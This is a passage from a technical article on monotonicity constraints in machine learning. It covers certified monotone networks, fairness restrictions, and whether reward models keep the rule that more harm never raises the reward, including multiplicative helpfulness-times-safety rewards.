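which is never negative. Sorting therefore cannot increase the error when the direction is correct, and it keeps the scores distinct. If the true values are 0.70 and 0.60, sorting removes the error entirely, whereas pooling leaves 0.005. If both true values are 0.60, sorting doesn't help and pooling halves the error.

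| Method | What the designer supplies | What it guarantees | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | A direction and a special architecture | The order holds at every input | Simple versions fit poorly or train slowly |
| Penalty | A direction, a penalty strength and a way to sample inputs | Nothing, though violations are usually small near the sampled inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
| Correction | A direction and a trained model | The order holds at the levels evaluated | Twenty levels of three restricted inputs need 8,000 evaluations per answer |

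All three methods also need a separate harm score, which a reward model that reads only text lacks.

### Proving that a trained network obeys the rule

Plotting the output against each restricted feature is not enough to check a model trained with a penalty. Suppose a model has two restricted features, each either 0 or 1, and scores (1, 1) at 0.5, (0, 1) and (1, 0) at 0.4, and (0, 0) at 0.6. Starting from (1, 1), lowering either feature alone lowers the score, as it should, but lowering both raises it. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) found a violation of this kind in a network that predicts whether a person will reoffend, trained on COMPAS, a data set of people arrested in Florida. The plots for the network's four restricted features all looked correct.

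Their method searches the whole range of inputs for the lowest slope. Consider a two-layer ReLU network,

f(x) = Σ aᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ).

Each unit i is either on or off, and it adds aᵢwᵢₗ to the slope in feature l when it is on. The slope therefore depends only on which units are on. Let zᵢ be 1 if unit i is on and 0 if it is off, and let uᵢ and lᵢ be the largest and smallest values that wᵢ·x + bᵢ can take. Two inequalities tie the switch to the input:

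wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and wᵢ·x + bᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ).

Minimising the slope under these conditions is a mixed integer linear programme, a standard type of problem with some whole-number variables, and commercial solvers exist for it. If the minimum slope is zero or higher, the network is monotone.

The network f(x) = 2 max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) is increasing for x between 0 and 1, but a check of the weights' signs would not certify it because the second unit contributes −1 to the slope. That unit is on only above 0.5, where the first contributes 2, so the slope never falls below 1. The function is concave, and a ReLU network with non-negative weights could not represent it. In one of the networks that Liu and colleagues certified, 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from restricted inputs to the output had a negative product of weights.

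The method trains such a network with a penalty on wrong-way slopes at 1,024 random inputs per step, then checks it with the solver. If the network fails, the method multiplies the penalty strength by ten and trains again. With 100 units in the first layer, a check took less than four seconds on a 48-core computer. An exact answer becomes impractical at around a thousand on-off variables, but the solver can stop early with a lower bound on the slope, and a bound of zero or higher is enough to pass the check. For deeper networks, the method splits the layers into pairs and requires each pair to be monotone, which is stricter than necessary.

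*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking an arbitrary trained network for monotonicity is computationally as hard as certifying its robustness, that is, proving that small changes to an input cannot change the output too much. The same solvers therefore work for both. Liu and colleagues had expected monotonicity to be harder in practice, because it concerns the whole range of inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one. The 2026 paper also shows that, for networks with sigmoid activations, checking monotonicity is at least as hard as deciding whether a statement about polynomials holds for all real numbers. This explains why existing checkers either accept only piecewise-linear networks or sometimes fail to reach an answer. A whole language model is far larger than the networks Liu and colleagues checked, but a small network that computes a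 reward from a harm score and a few other numbers is within range.

### Checking by random queries

Someone who can run a model but not see its weights can still test it for monotonicity. Computer scientists study this problem for Boolean functions, which take n inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. A function is ε-far from monotone if making it monotone requires changing its output on at least a fraction ε of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations. A tester must accept any monotone function and reject any ε-far function, in each case with probability at least 2/3.

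The best known tester needs about √n queries, up to logarithmic factors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* that no tester can do substantially better. For any constant c > 0, there is an ε for which every tester needs on the order of n^(1/2 − c) queries, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers. The previous lower bound was about n^(1/3).

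Chen and colleagues build on an earlier construction that helps explain why the problem is hard. It divides the inputs into a huge number of regions, and in each region the output depends on one secret input. The output either equals the secret input, which is monotone, or is its opposite. To tell these cases apart, a tester must find two points in the same region that differ in the secret input. Changing many more than √n inputs at once usually moves a point out of its region, so each query can check only about √n of the n candidates. Testers can exploit the structure of this construction to distinguish the cases with fewer queries, and Chen and colleagues prevent this by nesting the regions in many levels.

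A tester that makes √n queries checks very few of the possible cases. With 100 inputs, √n is 10 and there are about 10³⁰ cases. So few queries can be enough because the tester doesn't have to detect rare violations. A function that breaks the rule on one case in a million is not 0.01-far from monotone, so a tester may accept it.

The harm rule restricts only one input, which makes random checks easier still. Each check draws an answer's other features at random, picks two harm levels and compares the two scores. If at least 1% of such pairs break the rule, 300 checks have at least a 95% chance of finding a violation, however many other features there are. Finding none in 300 checks therefore supports the claim that fewer than 1% of pairs break the rule, but only for pairs drawn the same way.

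### Effects on accuracy

Recent monotone networks have very similar scores on the standard benchmarks. Besides COMPAS, the table covers loan defaults, blog comments, car fuel consumption and heart disease. Higher accuracy and lower error are better.

| Data set and measure | Monotone XGBoost | Liu and colleagues | Sartor and colleagues | Krasnov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, accuracy | 68.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
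| Loan defaults, accuracy | 63.7% | 65.2% | 65.4% | 65.5% |
| Blog comments, root mean squared error | 0.176 | 0.158 | 0.149 | 0.154 |
| Car fuel consumption, mean squared error | – | – | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| Heart disease, accuracy | – | – | 94% | 89.6% |

The COMPAS test set that Liu and colleagues used has 1,235 people, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst methods in the table. The choice of activation can matter as much as the choice of method. On COMPAS, networks with non-negative weights reached 67.3% accuracy with ReLU in Liu and colleagues' experiments and 69.3% with sigmoids in Sartor and colleagues' experiments. However, *Learning Monotonic Probabilities with a Generative Cost Model* (2025) found that a basic network with positive weights did poorly on most of six public data sets.

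These benchmarks compare monotone models with one another, so they do not measure how the restriction itself affects accuracy. Krasnov and colleagues compare a monotone network with the same type of network without the restriction, using artificial data where the truth is a polynomial that rises in every input. With four inputs, the median squared error was 0.01 for the monotone network and 105 for the unrestricted one. With six inputs, the errors were 0.05 and 16,063. Errors that large mean the unrestricted network failed completely on this task, so the result is little evidence of how much the restriction would improve on an unrestricted model that works.

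Other comparisons are less favourable. Ben-David, Sterling and Tran (2009), in *Adding monotonicity to learning algorithms may impair their accuracy*, tested eight classifiers on fifteen real data sets. Those that guaranteed monotone classifications had no meaningful statistical advantage over a simple majority-based classifier. These algorithms predate the networks in the table, but the result is a reason not to assume that a plausible direction will improve predictions.

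*Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025) reports mixed results for graph neural networks that predict missing facts in a database of linked facts. The monotone versions were about 5% less accurate than the standard ones on data sets whose underlying patterns are monotone by design. On two other data sets they did better, clearly on one and slightly on the other. The paper calls these results somewhat surprising, since the restriction would be expected to help most where the patterns are monotone. Evidently, restricting a network in the correct direction doesn't guarantee better results when the restriction also changes how well the network trains.

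### Ethical rules as restrictions

Wang and Gupta imposed monotonicity mainly to make models follow two ethical principles, rather than to improve accuracy. The models should never penalise a good attribute, and they should favour the less fortunate when all else is equal. Wang and Gupta credit Cole and Williamson with a similar idea at the same time, framed as a way to avoid resentment.

Wang and Gupta's introductory example is a model that scores job applicants by years of experience. The training labels contain age discrimination, so the best-fitting curve falls for the most experienced applicants. It also dips among applicants with little experience, because it overfits. A monotone fit removes both declines. But where biased labels pull the scores down, the closest permitted curve is flat, so these applicants still don't get the higher scores that fair labels would have given them. Wang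 and Gupta point out that such a restriction can lower test accuracy if the test labels share the bias. In that case, the lower accuracy doesn't count against the restriction.

The experiments used three real data sets. Each restricted model is a sum of curves, one per feature. Each curve interpolates between 20 adjustable values, and training keeps these values in order for the restricted features.

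| Data set | Features | Restrictions | Test result without | Test result with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 2 | 2 | 94.89% accuracy | 94.97% |
| Credit default | 2 | 1 | 81.55% accuracy | 81.60% |
| Credit default | 24 | 6 | 82.02% accuracy | 80.86% |
| School funding | 2 | 2 | 0.517 AUC | 0.518 |
| School funding | 28 | 2 | 0.746 AUC | 0.746 |

AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

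The law school models use undergraduate grades and scores on the LSAT, the admission test, to predict whether a student will pass the bar exam. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, an unrestricted neural network rated a grade average of 2.7 above one of 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it rated an LSAT score of 10 above one of 15. The training set had 19,064 examples, but few for some combinations of grades and scores, and the network fitted noise there. Gradient-boosted trees had the same problem. Test accuracy is almost uninformative here because 94.86% of the students passed, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would do about as well. Checking accuracy alone would therefore not have revealed that the models sometimes rated students higher for lower grades or scores.

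The credit data cover 30,000 Taiwanese credit card users. Only 122 users in the training set were three or more months behind on a payment, and the unrestricted two-feature model gave users who were five or six months late a lower risk of default than those who were two or three months late. The restriction removed this reward for paying later. In the 24-feature model, test accuracy fell by 1.16 percentage points. Wang and Gupta attribute the drop to chance, because training accuracy fell by only 0.09 points. That explanation is doubtful. With about 6,000 test users, each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the difference between two models usually varies less when both are tested on the same users.

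The school funding data contain 619,327 requests that teachers posted on DonorsChoose.org, a site where donors pay for classroom projects. The models predict which requests the site will label "exciting". The label depends partly on whether a request is fully funded, and 5.91% of requests receive it. The restrictions require that a poorer school or a project that reaches more students must never lower the score. The unrestricted two-feature model gave schools at the second-highest of four poverty levels lower scores than schools one level richer, regardless of how many students the project reached.

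Wang and Gupta also compared average treatment across poverty levels. The parity violation is the largest amount by which a richer level's selection rate exceeds a poorer level's. The opportunity violation is the same quantity, calculated only for requests that were actually exciting.

| Features | Restrictions | Parity violation | Opportunity violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0.00704 | 0.00707 |
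| 2 | 2 | 0.00017 | 0.00037 |
| 28 | None | 0.00751 | 0.00397 |
| 28 | 2 | 0.00261 | 0.00331 |

The restrictions reduced every violation but did not eliminate any. All the violations were under one percentage point to begin with, so these data provide little evidence of what the restrictions would do where the groups' averages are far apart.

### Why group averages can still be in the wrong order

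The remaining violations are possible because of Simpson's paradox, since a ceteris paribus rule does not control the mix of features in each group. Let f(x, j) ≤ f(x, k) for every x, so that group k should never score lower than group j, and let p(x|j) be the share of group j that has features x. If no score is negative, Wang and Gupta's bound follows in three steps:

average for j = Σ f(x, j) p(x|j)

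≤ Σ f(x, k) p(x|j)

= Σ f(x, k) × [p(x|j) / p(x|k)] × p(x|k)

≤ C × average for k,

where C is the largest value of the ratio in brackets. The first inequality is the ceteris paribus rule. If both groups have the same mix of features, C is 1 and the averages are in the right order. Otherwise group j may have more of the features that score highly.

The bound was loose in the earlier example of useful and useless answers, but Wang and Gupta give an example in which the averages differ by the full factor C. An admissions score must never fall as a student's poverty level rises. One type of student scores 1.5 at both poverty levels 1 and 2, and the other scores 0 at both. The high-scoring type makes up 90% of students at level 1 and 10% at level 2. The average score therefore falls from 1.35 at level 1 to 0.15 at level 2, a factor of 9, although students of the same type get the same score at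 both levels.

Adding features can raise C but never lower it, because the ratio for a coarse description is an average of the ratios for the finer descriptions within it. This fits the funding results, where the restrictions reduced the parity violation by 98% with two features and by 65% with 28. A reward model uses thousands of features, and if any combination of them occurs among harmful answers but never among harmless ones, C is infinite and the bound gives no limit.

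For yes-or-no decisions, Wang and Gupta prove another bound. The acceptance rate of group j divided by that of group k is at most

[p(x|j) / p(x|k)] × [p(x|accepted, k) / p(x|accepted, j)]

for every x that occurs among accepted cases in both groups, so one can choose the x that gives the smallest value. Computing it requires the model's decisions, which makes it a check on an existing model and not a guarantee in advance. A similar bound covers the opportunity violation.

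Projecting a model onto the monotone functions can even worsen the violation between one pair of groups. Suppose the high-scoring type had originally scored 1.0 at level 1 and 0.5 at level 2. The average scores at those levels would be 0.90 and 0.05, a gap of 0.85. In Wang and Gupta's example, pooling with neighbouring levels raises both of the type's scores to 1.5, and the gap grows to 1.20. Only the comparison between the groups that should be lowest and highest cannot get worse. Projection never raises the lowest group's score, because moving it back down would keep the order and bring the projected model closer to the original. For the same reason, it never lowers the highest group's score.

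Equal averages do not ensure equal treatment of individuals either. Suppose men and women had the same distribution of heights, and a team accepted all men above the median height and all women below it. Both sexes would have the same acceptance rate, but at every height the team would accept everyone of one sex and no one of the other.

Wang and Gupta acknowledge that the designer must identify and restrict every relevant feature, because an unrestricted feature that correlates with a sensitive one can bring the discrimination back. They also note that the method does not apply directly to inputs without an order, such as photos, addresses and voice signals.

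### Later evidence from credit scoring

Koklev trained tree models with and without monotonicity restrictions on the same five credit data sets, including the Taiwanese one, and computed the percentage loss in AUC caused by the restrictions. He then repeated the test with every direction reversed. The losses with the stated directions are averages over three software libraries, while those with reversed directions come from XGBoost alone.

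| Data set | Training cases | Restricted features | Loss, stated directions | Loss, reversed directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| Polish bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% | about 3.7% |
| German credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% | 2.5% |

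On the Taiwanese data, the loss was statistically significant in all three libraries. Koklev used different models and restricted nine features instead of six, but the result suggests that the drop in Wang and Gupta's 24-feature model was at least partly real.

The two largest data sets give the best evidence that stated directions can be imposed with almost no loss in performance. Reversing the directions on the same data reduced performance by between 10% and 21%. On the Polish data, the stated directions lowered AUC substantially and also made the predicted probabilities less accurate, with a squared error about 13% higher. Reversing all 41 directions made the loss in AUC only 1.6 times as large. Koklev attributes the large loss to the high number of restrictions relative to the sample. But he also suggests reconsidering a set of restrictions when it reduces performance about as much as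 the reversed set does, and by that standard some of the 41 directions may be wrong.

These losses are probably smaller than the loss from imposing a norm that the data contradict. Koklev chose directions on economic grounds, checked them against the training data and left unrestricted any features with mixed evidence. But an employer who wants experience never to count against an applicant would keep that restriction even if past hiring decisions favored less experienced applicants.

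## Do reward models respect an agreed direction without being forced to?

Ordinary Bradley-Terry training imposes no direction on a reward model. The best-fitting reward can reverse a preference that all the raters share, such as a preference for less harmful answers, even if no rater ever makes a mistake.

### Raters and principles as directions

Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), using a framework they call linear social choice. Each output is a vector x of d numerical features. Each rater i has a direction vᵢ and prefers output a to output b when vᵢ·a > vᵢ·b. The reward has the same form, r(x) = θ·x, and training chooses the θ with the lowest total loss over all the raters' comparisons. This corresponds to training only the last layer of a reward model while the rest of the network stays fixed.

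In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) apply the framework to written principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity. Each principle replaces a rater, and the output that better satisfies it counts as the preferred one. They consider this the more realistic use, because agreement on a comparison is more common among a few principles than among a large group of people.

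Pareto optimality requires that an output that is better according to every rater or principle also gets the higher reward. It is a shape restriction on a partial order that ranks two outputs only when all the principles agree. For a linear reward, it amounts to a sign constraint. If some change to an output would improve it on every principle, then θ rewards all such changes exactly when θ is a weighted sum of the directions vᵢ, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Such a sum clearly rewards these changes, and the converse is a standard result about linear inequalities. Ordinary training searches over every θ, including those that need a negative weight.

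Ge and colleagues proved that the best-fitting reward model can violate Pareto optimality under two kinds of loss. The first is any convex loss that never decreases as the rejected output's lead in reward grows and that can fall below its value at a tie. The Bradley-Terry loss is of this kind. The second is any strictly convex loss that decreases in places as that lead grows.

Their proof uses two groups of raters who rank three outputs, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), in opposite orders. Two thirds of the raters have the direction (1, 4) and rank them a, b, c. The others have the direction (−1, 0) and rank them c, b, a. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) points out that the larger group's direction in the original proof needs correcting, and (1, 4) works. The best Bradley-Terry fit is θ ≈ (0.47, 0).

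Adding a near-copy of each output hardly changes the fit. The copy of c is c′ = (−0.01, 0.005). Both groups score c′ at 0.01 and c at 0, so every rater prefers c′. The fitted reward is about −0.005 for c′ and 0 for c. If the two groups stand for helpfulness and low toxicity, c is less helpful and more toxic than c′ but gets a higher reward.

### Why the fit reverses a shared preference

Hollender and Kraiczy reduce the problem to one rater and three outputs. The rater's direction is (0.5, 1), and the outputs are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The rater scores a at 0.5, c at 0.005 and b at 0, and so prefers a to c and c to b. If θ must have length 1, the best fit is about (1, 0.004), which gives c a reward of −0.01 and b a reward of 0, reversing the rater's preference for c over b.

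Ranking c at least as high as b requires θ₂ to be at least as large as θ₁. The best unit vector that satisfies this is (0.71, 0.71), which ranks b and c equally. The table compares its losses with those of the best fit.

| Comparison | Distance between the outputs | Loss at the best fit | Loss at (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1.00 | 0.313 | 0.401 |
| a over c | 1.01 | 0.311 | 0.401 |
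| c over b | 0.014 | 0.698 | 0.693 |
| Total | | 1.322 | 1.495 |

Giving b and c equal rewards lowers the loss on their own comparison by 0.005 but raises it on the other two by 0.178. The outputs b and c are so close together that no unit vector can give them very different rewards, so ranking them wrongly adds very little loss. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the fixed length of θ as a budget, and training uses it on comparisons that are frequent or whose outputs are far apart.

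Without the length limit, the problem would disappear in this example. Multiplying the rater's own direction by 1,000 would produce reward gaps of 500, 495 and 5, all in the right order, with a total loss below 0.01. But when raters disagree, the loss limits the length. If two thirds of them prefer a to b and one third prefer b to a, the loss is lowest when a's reward exceeds b's by log 2, or about 0.69, and a larger gap increases it. This is why Ge and colleagues' example needs no explicit limit.

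The fit depends on both the lengths of the differences between outputs and how often each comparison appears. If we rescale every difference to length 1 in the one-rater example, the best unit vector becomes about (0.68, 0.73), which ranks c above b. But if the two comparisons that involve a then appeared twice as often, the fit would reverse b and c again. A reward model could misjudge harm in the same way when most comparisons in its data set are between answers that differ greatly in usefulness and only slightly in harm.

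### Does a more flexible reward help?

The failure depends on the reward model being unable to set each output's score independently. Ge and colleagues cite a proof by Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia that Bradley-Terry training satisfies Pareto optimality when each output has its own free reward. If the data contain every comparison equally often, the fitted rewards rank outputs by how often they win. If every rater prefers output a to output b, then a must beat the remaining outputs at least as often as b does, so a ranks above b. However, a reward model is meant to score new answers, which it can't do if it only learns a separate reward for each existing output.

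Hollender and Kraiczy examined two kinds of reward between these extremes. For both, they assumed a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero. Their first theorem shows that, for any fixed maximum degree, there is a set of outputs with only two features, and three raters, for which the best polynomial reward violates Pareto optimality.

The construction for degree k uses k(k + 1) + 2 outputs and three raters. Two raters care only about the first feature and the third only about the second, and each wants more of the feature they care about. The construction starts with two outputs at the same point and computes the ideal free rewards for the whole set. It then places the other outputs so that −x − y matches these rewards exactly and no other polynomial of degree k does. Finally, it moves one of the two coinciding outputs slightly upwards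 in both features. Every rater now prefers the moved output to the one left in place, but the best polynomial is still close to −x − y, so in that region it falls as either feature improves and gives the moved output a lower reward.

The other theorem covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For every fixed width of at least two, the best network under some finite limit on parameter size can violate Pareto optimality, again with two features and three raters. The number of outputs the construction needs grows with the cube of the width, from 27 for two hidden units to 1,683 for ten.

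These theorems do not cover large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to networks of any fixed depth and width on top of fixed features, and to transformers of fixed size, but they have no proof. The theorems also assume fixed features, whereas training a full reward model changes them. Each theorem shows that some data set causes a violation, and these data sets are carefully constructed to do so. A low training loss therefore does not guarantee Pareto optimality, even with perfect raters, but we cannot estimate from the theorems how often a real reward model violates Pareto optimality.

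### Changing the comparisons

Developers can also influence which comparisons the model sees. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear reward satisfies Pareto optimality if the comparisons cover all directions equally and all have the same length. They also assume that at least two raters have different directions and that the loss is convex, never decreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.

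The proof uses the symmetry of the data. With uniform comparisons, a rater's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the rater's direction, and a smaller angle means a lower loss. Suppose every rater favours some change x but θ does not. Then we can turn θ towards x, without changing its length, in a way that reduces its angle to every rater's direction. This lowers every rater's loss, so the original θ was not the best fit.

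Both conditions on the data matter. An earlier abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* stated that uniform coverage alone restores the guarantees. The later version shows that the Bradley-Terry loss can still violate Pareto optimality under uniform coverage if comparisons are longer in some directions than in others. Lengths may vary as long as they vary in the same way in every direction.

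Developers can equalise the lengths of the differences between outputs by rescaling them before computing the loss. Equalising the directions is harder because it may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. With thousands of features, there are many directions to cover, and Hollender and Kraiczy do not establish how many comparisons would be enough.

Uniform data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency, a stronger axiom that requires the reward to follow the majority on every pair whenever some permitted reward can do so. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is desirable here. With two groups of raters, the reward would have to follow the first group's direction completely if that group had 51% support, and the second group's if the first had 49%, even though a compromise might be better.

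### Enforcing agreement by linear programming

Ge and colleagues instead write the agreed preferences as constraints on a voting rule. The rule scores each output by the number of other outputs that a majority ranks below it. It then fills the ranking from the top, choosing for each place the highest-scoring output that a linear reward can put there without reversing any unanimous preference. This constraint is necessary because, as they also prove, every linear rule that uses only majority preferences can violate Pareto optimality.

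This rule assumes that some linear reward could reproduce each rater's full ranking. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that assumption by giving each output c its own correction, or slack, ε_c:

r(c) = θ·x_c + ε_c.

Their linear program minimises the sum of the absolute slacks, subject to

θ·(x_a − x_b) + ε_a − ε_b ≥ η

for every pair in which all raters, or a majority of them, prefer a to b. The margin η is the smallest permitted gap in reward. No entry of θ may exceed 1 in size, since otherwise one could meet any achievable margin by making θ longer. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the program drops enough of them to break it but keeps all the unanimous ones.

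In the one-rater example, θ = (0.02, 1) puts every pair in the right order with a gap of almost 0.01, so the program needs no slack if the margin is smaller than that gap. Slack becomes necessary when no linear reward can produce the order. Suppose three outputs have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and everyone ranks the middle one first, then the output at 2, then the one at 0. A linear reward can only rise or fall as the feature increases, so it cannot rank the middle output first. With a margin of 0.1, the solution with the least total slack is θ = 0.05, with a slack of 0.15 for the middle output. The total slack measures how far a linear reward is from satisfying the agreed preferences, much as the distance to a projection measures how far data are from a monotone sequence.

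For m outputs, the total slack is at most η times m²/4, and Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half of that. But each slack belongs to one output, so new answers can be scored only with θ, which may still reverse some agreed pairs on its own. A second version of the program therefore also penalises each pair for which θ alone falls short of the margin. This leaves fewer violations but requires more slack.

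Nasipuri and colleagues tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, which writes statements for groups deliberating on a topic. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. Each test combined 500 cases, giving 2,000 statements with 768 features each. The table shows the share of agreed pairs that θ alone put in the wrong order.

| Method | All agreed pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
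|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Smallest total slack | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Slack plus penalty | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

Violations fell from 17.51% to 1.39%, a drop of about nine in ten. The paper reports this as a reduction of 16.12%, but the figure is in percentage points. The total slack was only about 0.002, compared with a general limit of 10 for this many outputs and the margin used.

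Most of the improvement is in majority preferences. For Pareto optimality, the fall is from 2.24% to 0.44%. These percentages refer to the same pairs that the programs used as constraints. With 768 adjustable coefficients and at most 3,000 pairs, a method can fit many pairs without learning anything that carries over to new statements, so the table is weak evidence about new answers. Still, the 2.24% figure shows that ordinary training reverses some unanimous preferences on real data, at least when the reward is linear and the features are fixed.

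### Does training on a preference raise the preferred answer?

Researchers also use the word monotonicity for a property of how a model responds to training data. If a rater prefers answer y to answer z, adding that comparison to the data should help y. The harm rule is instead about how the reward responds to harm.

Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) show in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* that the answer depends on what one measures. They prove that adding a comparison that prefers y to z, with a very small weight, never lowers y's score relative to z's. This holds for Bradley-Terry training and many related methods, provided that training had reached a well-defined local minimum of the loss. It also holds for comparisons of any weight if the loss is convex, as with linear scores, and training includes a suitable penalty on the parameters.

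But the score of y can fall. Suppose the scores are linear in the features, which are (1, 0) for y and (2, 1) for z. A training step on the preference for y moves θ in the direction of y − z = (−1, −1). A step equal to this vector lowers the score of y by 1 and that of z by 3, so the gap grows by 2, as the theorem requires.

Bareilles and colleagues trained six Llama models, with between 1 and 8 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. After individual training steps, the score of the preferred answer sometimes fell and that of the rejected answer sometimes rose. The researchers give conditions under which this cannot happen, but consider them very unlikely to hold for language models because they involve every possible answer to a prompt.

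Only the gap between the two answers' rewards matters for a separate reward model, because comparisons identify only differences in reward. In direct preference optimisation, however, a fall in the probability of the preferred, less harmful answer is a problem, because other answers must then become more likely, and some of them may be worse than both answers in the pair. Even when the gap widens, the guarantee covers only the compared pair, so the reward may not fall as harm increases elsewhere.

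### How well do trained models order answers by severity?

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the safer of two answers, using pairs from the Safe-RLHF data set in which raters had preferred one answer because it was safer. Two safety classifiers and a general chat model, all with 8 or 9 billion parameters, were right in 59% to 64% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model trained on pairs ordered by severity reached 76%, but it had an advantage because its training data included other pairs from Safe-RLHF. The other three models were not general reward models, so their scores are only indirect evidence about the reward models that developers use for training.

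Another of their tests is closer to a ceteris paribus restriction because it keeps the conversation and the answer fixed and changes only the safety guideline, from a lenient version to a stricter one. The stricter guideline should never make the answer look safer. The three existing models ordered 61% to 65% of these pairs correctly on one data set and 53% to 60% on another, while the new model ordered 78% and 65% correctly. Some of the errors may lie in the test. A language model wrote the guidelines, and even after a statistical filter had removed pairs whose order was doubtful, the researchers agreed with the intended order in 85% of the 100 pairs they inspected by hand. Even so, 65% is far from the guarantee that a monotone construction would provide.

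A model can also contain information about severity without using it in the reward. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal features of a range of frozen reward models to separate harmless, slightly harmful and harmful answers. Accuracy ranged from 48% for UltraRM-13B to 87% for a model based on Llama 3.1. UltraRM's features were less informative about harm than those of an ordinary chat model of the same size, which reached 73%. High accuracy is necessary for a reward that falls with harm but does not guarantee one, because the final layer could still ignore the information or give it the wrong sign.

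Accuracy figures like these also count every reversed pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful during later training, while others are harmful. It notes that ranking accuracy is often a poor predictor of how well the trained language model will perform. Its own measures, which weight errors by their effect on training, usually predict performance better, though the correlation can still be weak. A reward model with 76% accuracy could therefore be better or worse for training than one with 70%, depending on which pairs it reverses.

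In *ManagerBench* (2025), which sets operational goals against human safety, language models avoided harm more often in scenarios that people had rated as more severe, but many still scored poorly in the severe ones. The test measures the models' choices, which depend on much more than the reward used in training.

### Values inherited from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that where comparisons leave the reward undetermined, it depends partly on pretraining, the initial training on text of the language model that becomes the reward model. They studied ten leading open reward models built on Llama or Gemma, two families of language models, and used each model's rewards to rank every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is.

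Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high rewards to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high rewards to words about relationships, such as "love", a medium-sized difference. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preferences, the top answer was a variant of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model. Gemma models also ranked words about care higher than Llama models did when the question asked for something good, and lower when it asked for something bad. The underlying language models showed the same split between achievement and relationships before any reward training.

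To test whether more comparisons would remove the gap, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both others after 100,000. Two reward models from another group, trained with a method that preserves more of the original language model, still had a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons.

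These experiments show that a reward can depend on the base model even when the preference data are identical, though they did not test the harm rule and most used one-word answers. If few comparisons test a direction, the base model may affect whether the reward follows it, even when all raters agree on it. Harm in free-form text is likely to be such a case.

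## How can "more harm never raises reward" be written into a reward?

Ordinary training can reverse a preference that every rater shares, so some developers build in the rule that more harm never raises reward. They can score harm separately and combine that score with the others through a formula whose output never rises with the harm score. Or they can construct pairs of training examples that differ only in severity of harm and train the reward model to score the more harmful one lower. The formula guarantees the rule for whatever harm score it receives, whereas training on ordered pairs only makes the rule more likely to hold.

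### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a formula when it trained GPT-5. Its approach, safe-completion training, rewards a model for helping as far as the safety policy allows, instead of teaching it either to comply or to refuse. As Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe it, one score h measures an answer's helpfulness and another, s, measures how well it follows the safety policy. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is

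r = h × s.

The slope of the reward with respect to safety is the helpfulness score, ∂r/∂s = h. This score is never negative, so a less safe answer cannot get a higher reward if it is equally helpful. But the penalty for harm depends on how helpful the answer is. A fall in safety from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the reward by 0.09 when helpfulness is 0.9, but only by 0.01 when it is 0.1. At zero helpfulness, safety has no effect on the reward, so an insulting reply that ignores the question gets the same reward as a harmless reply that ignores it. Severe or definite violations all have a safety score of 0, so a definite violation and a much worse one also get the same reward, zero.

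Multiplying helpfulness by safety also lets helpfulness make up for harm. An answer with helpfulness 0.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.36, while one with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 scores 0.45. At a safety of 0.5, any helpfulness above 0.72 beats the safer answer. This doesn't break the harm rule, because the rule only compares answers that are alike in everything except harm.

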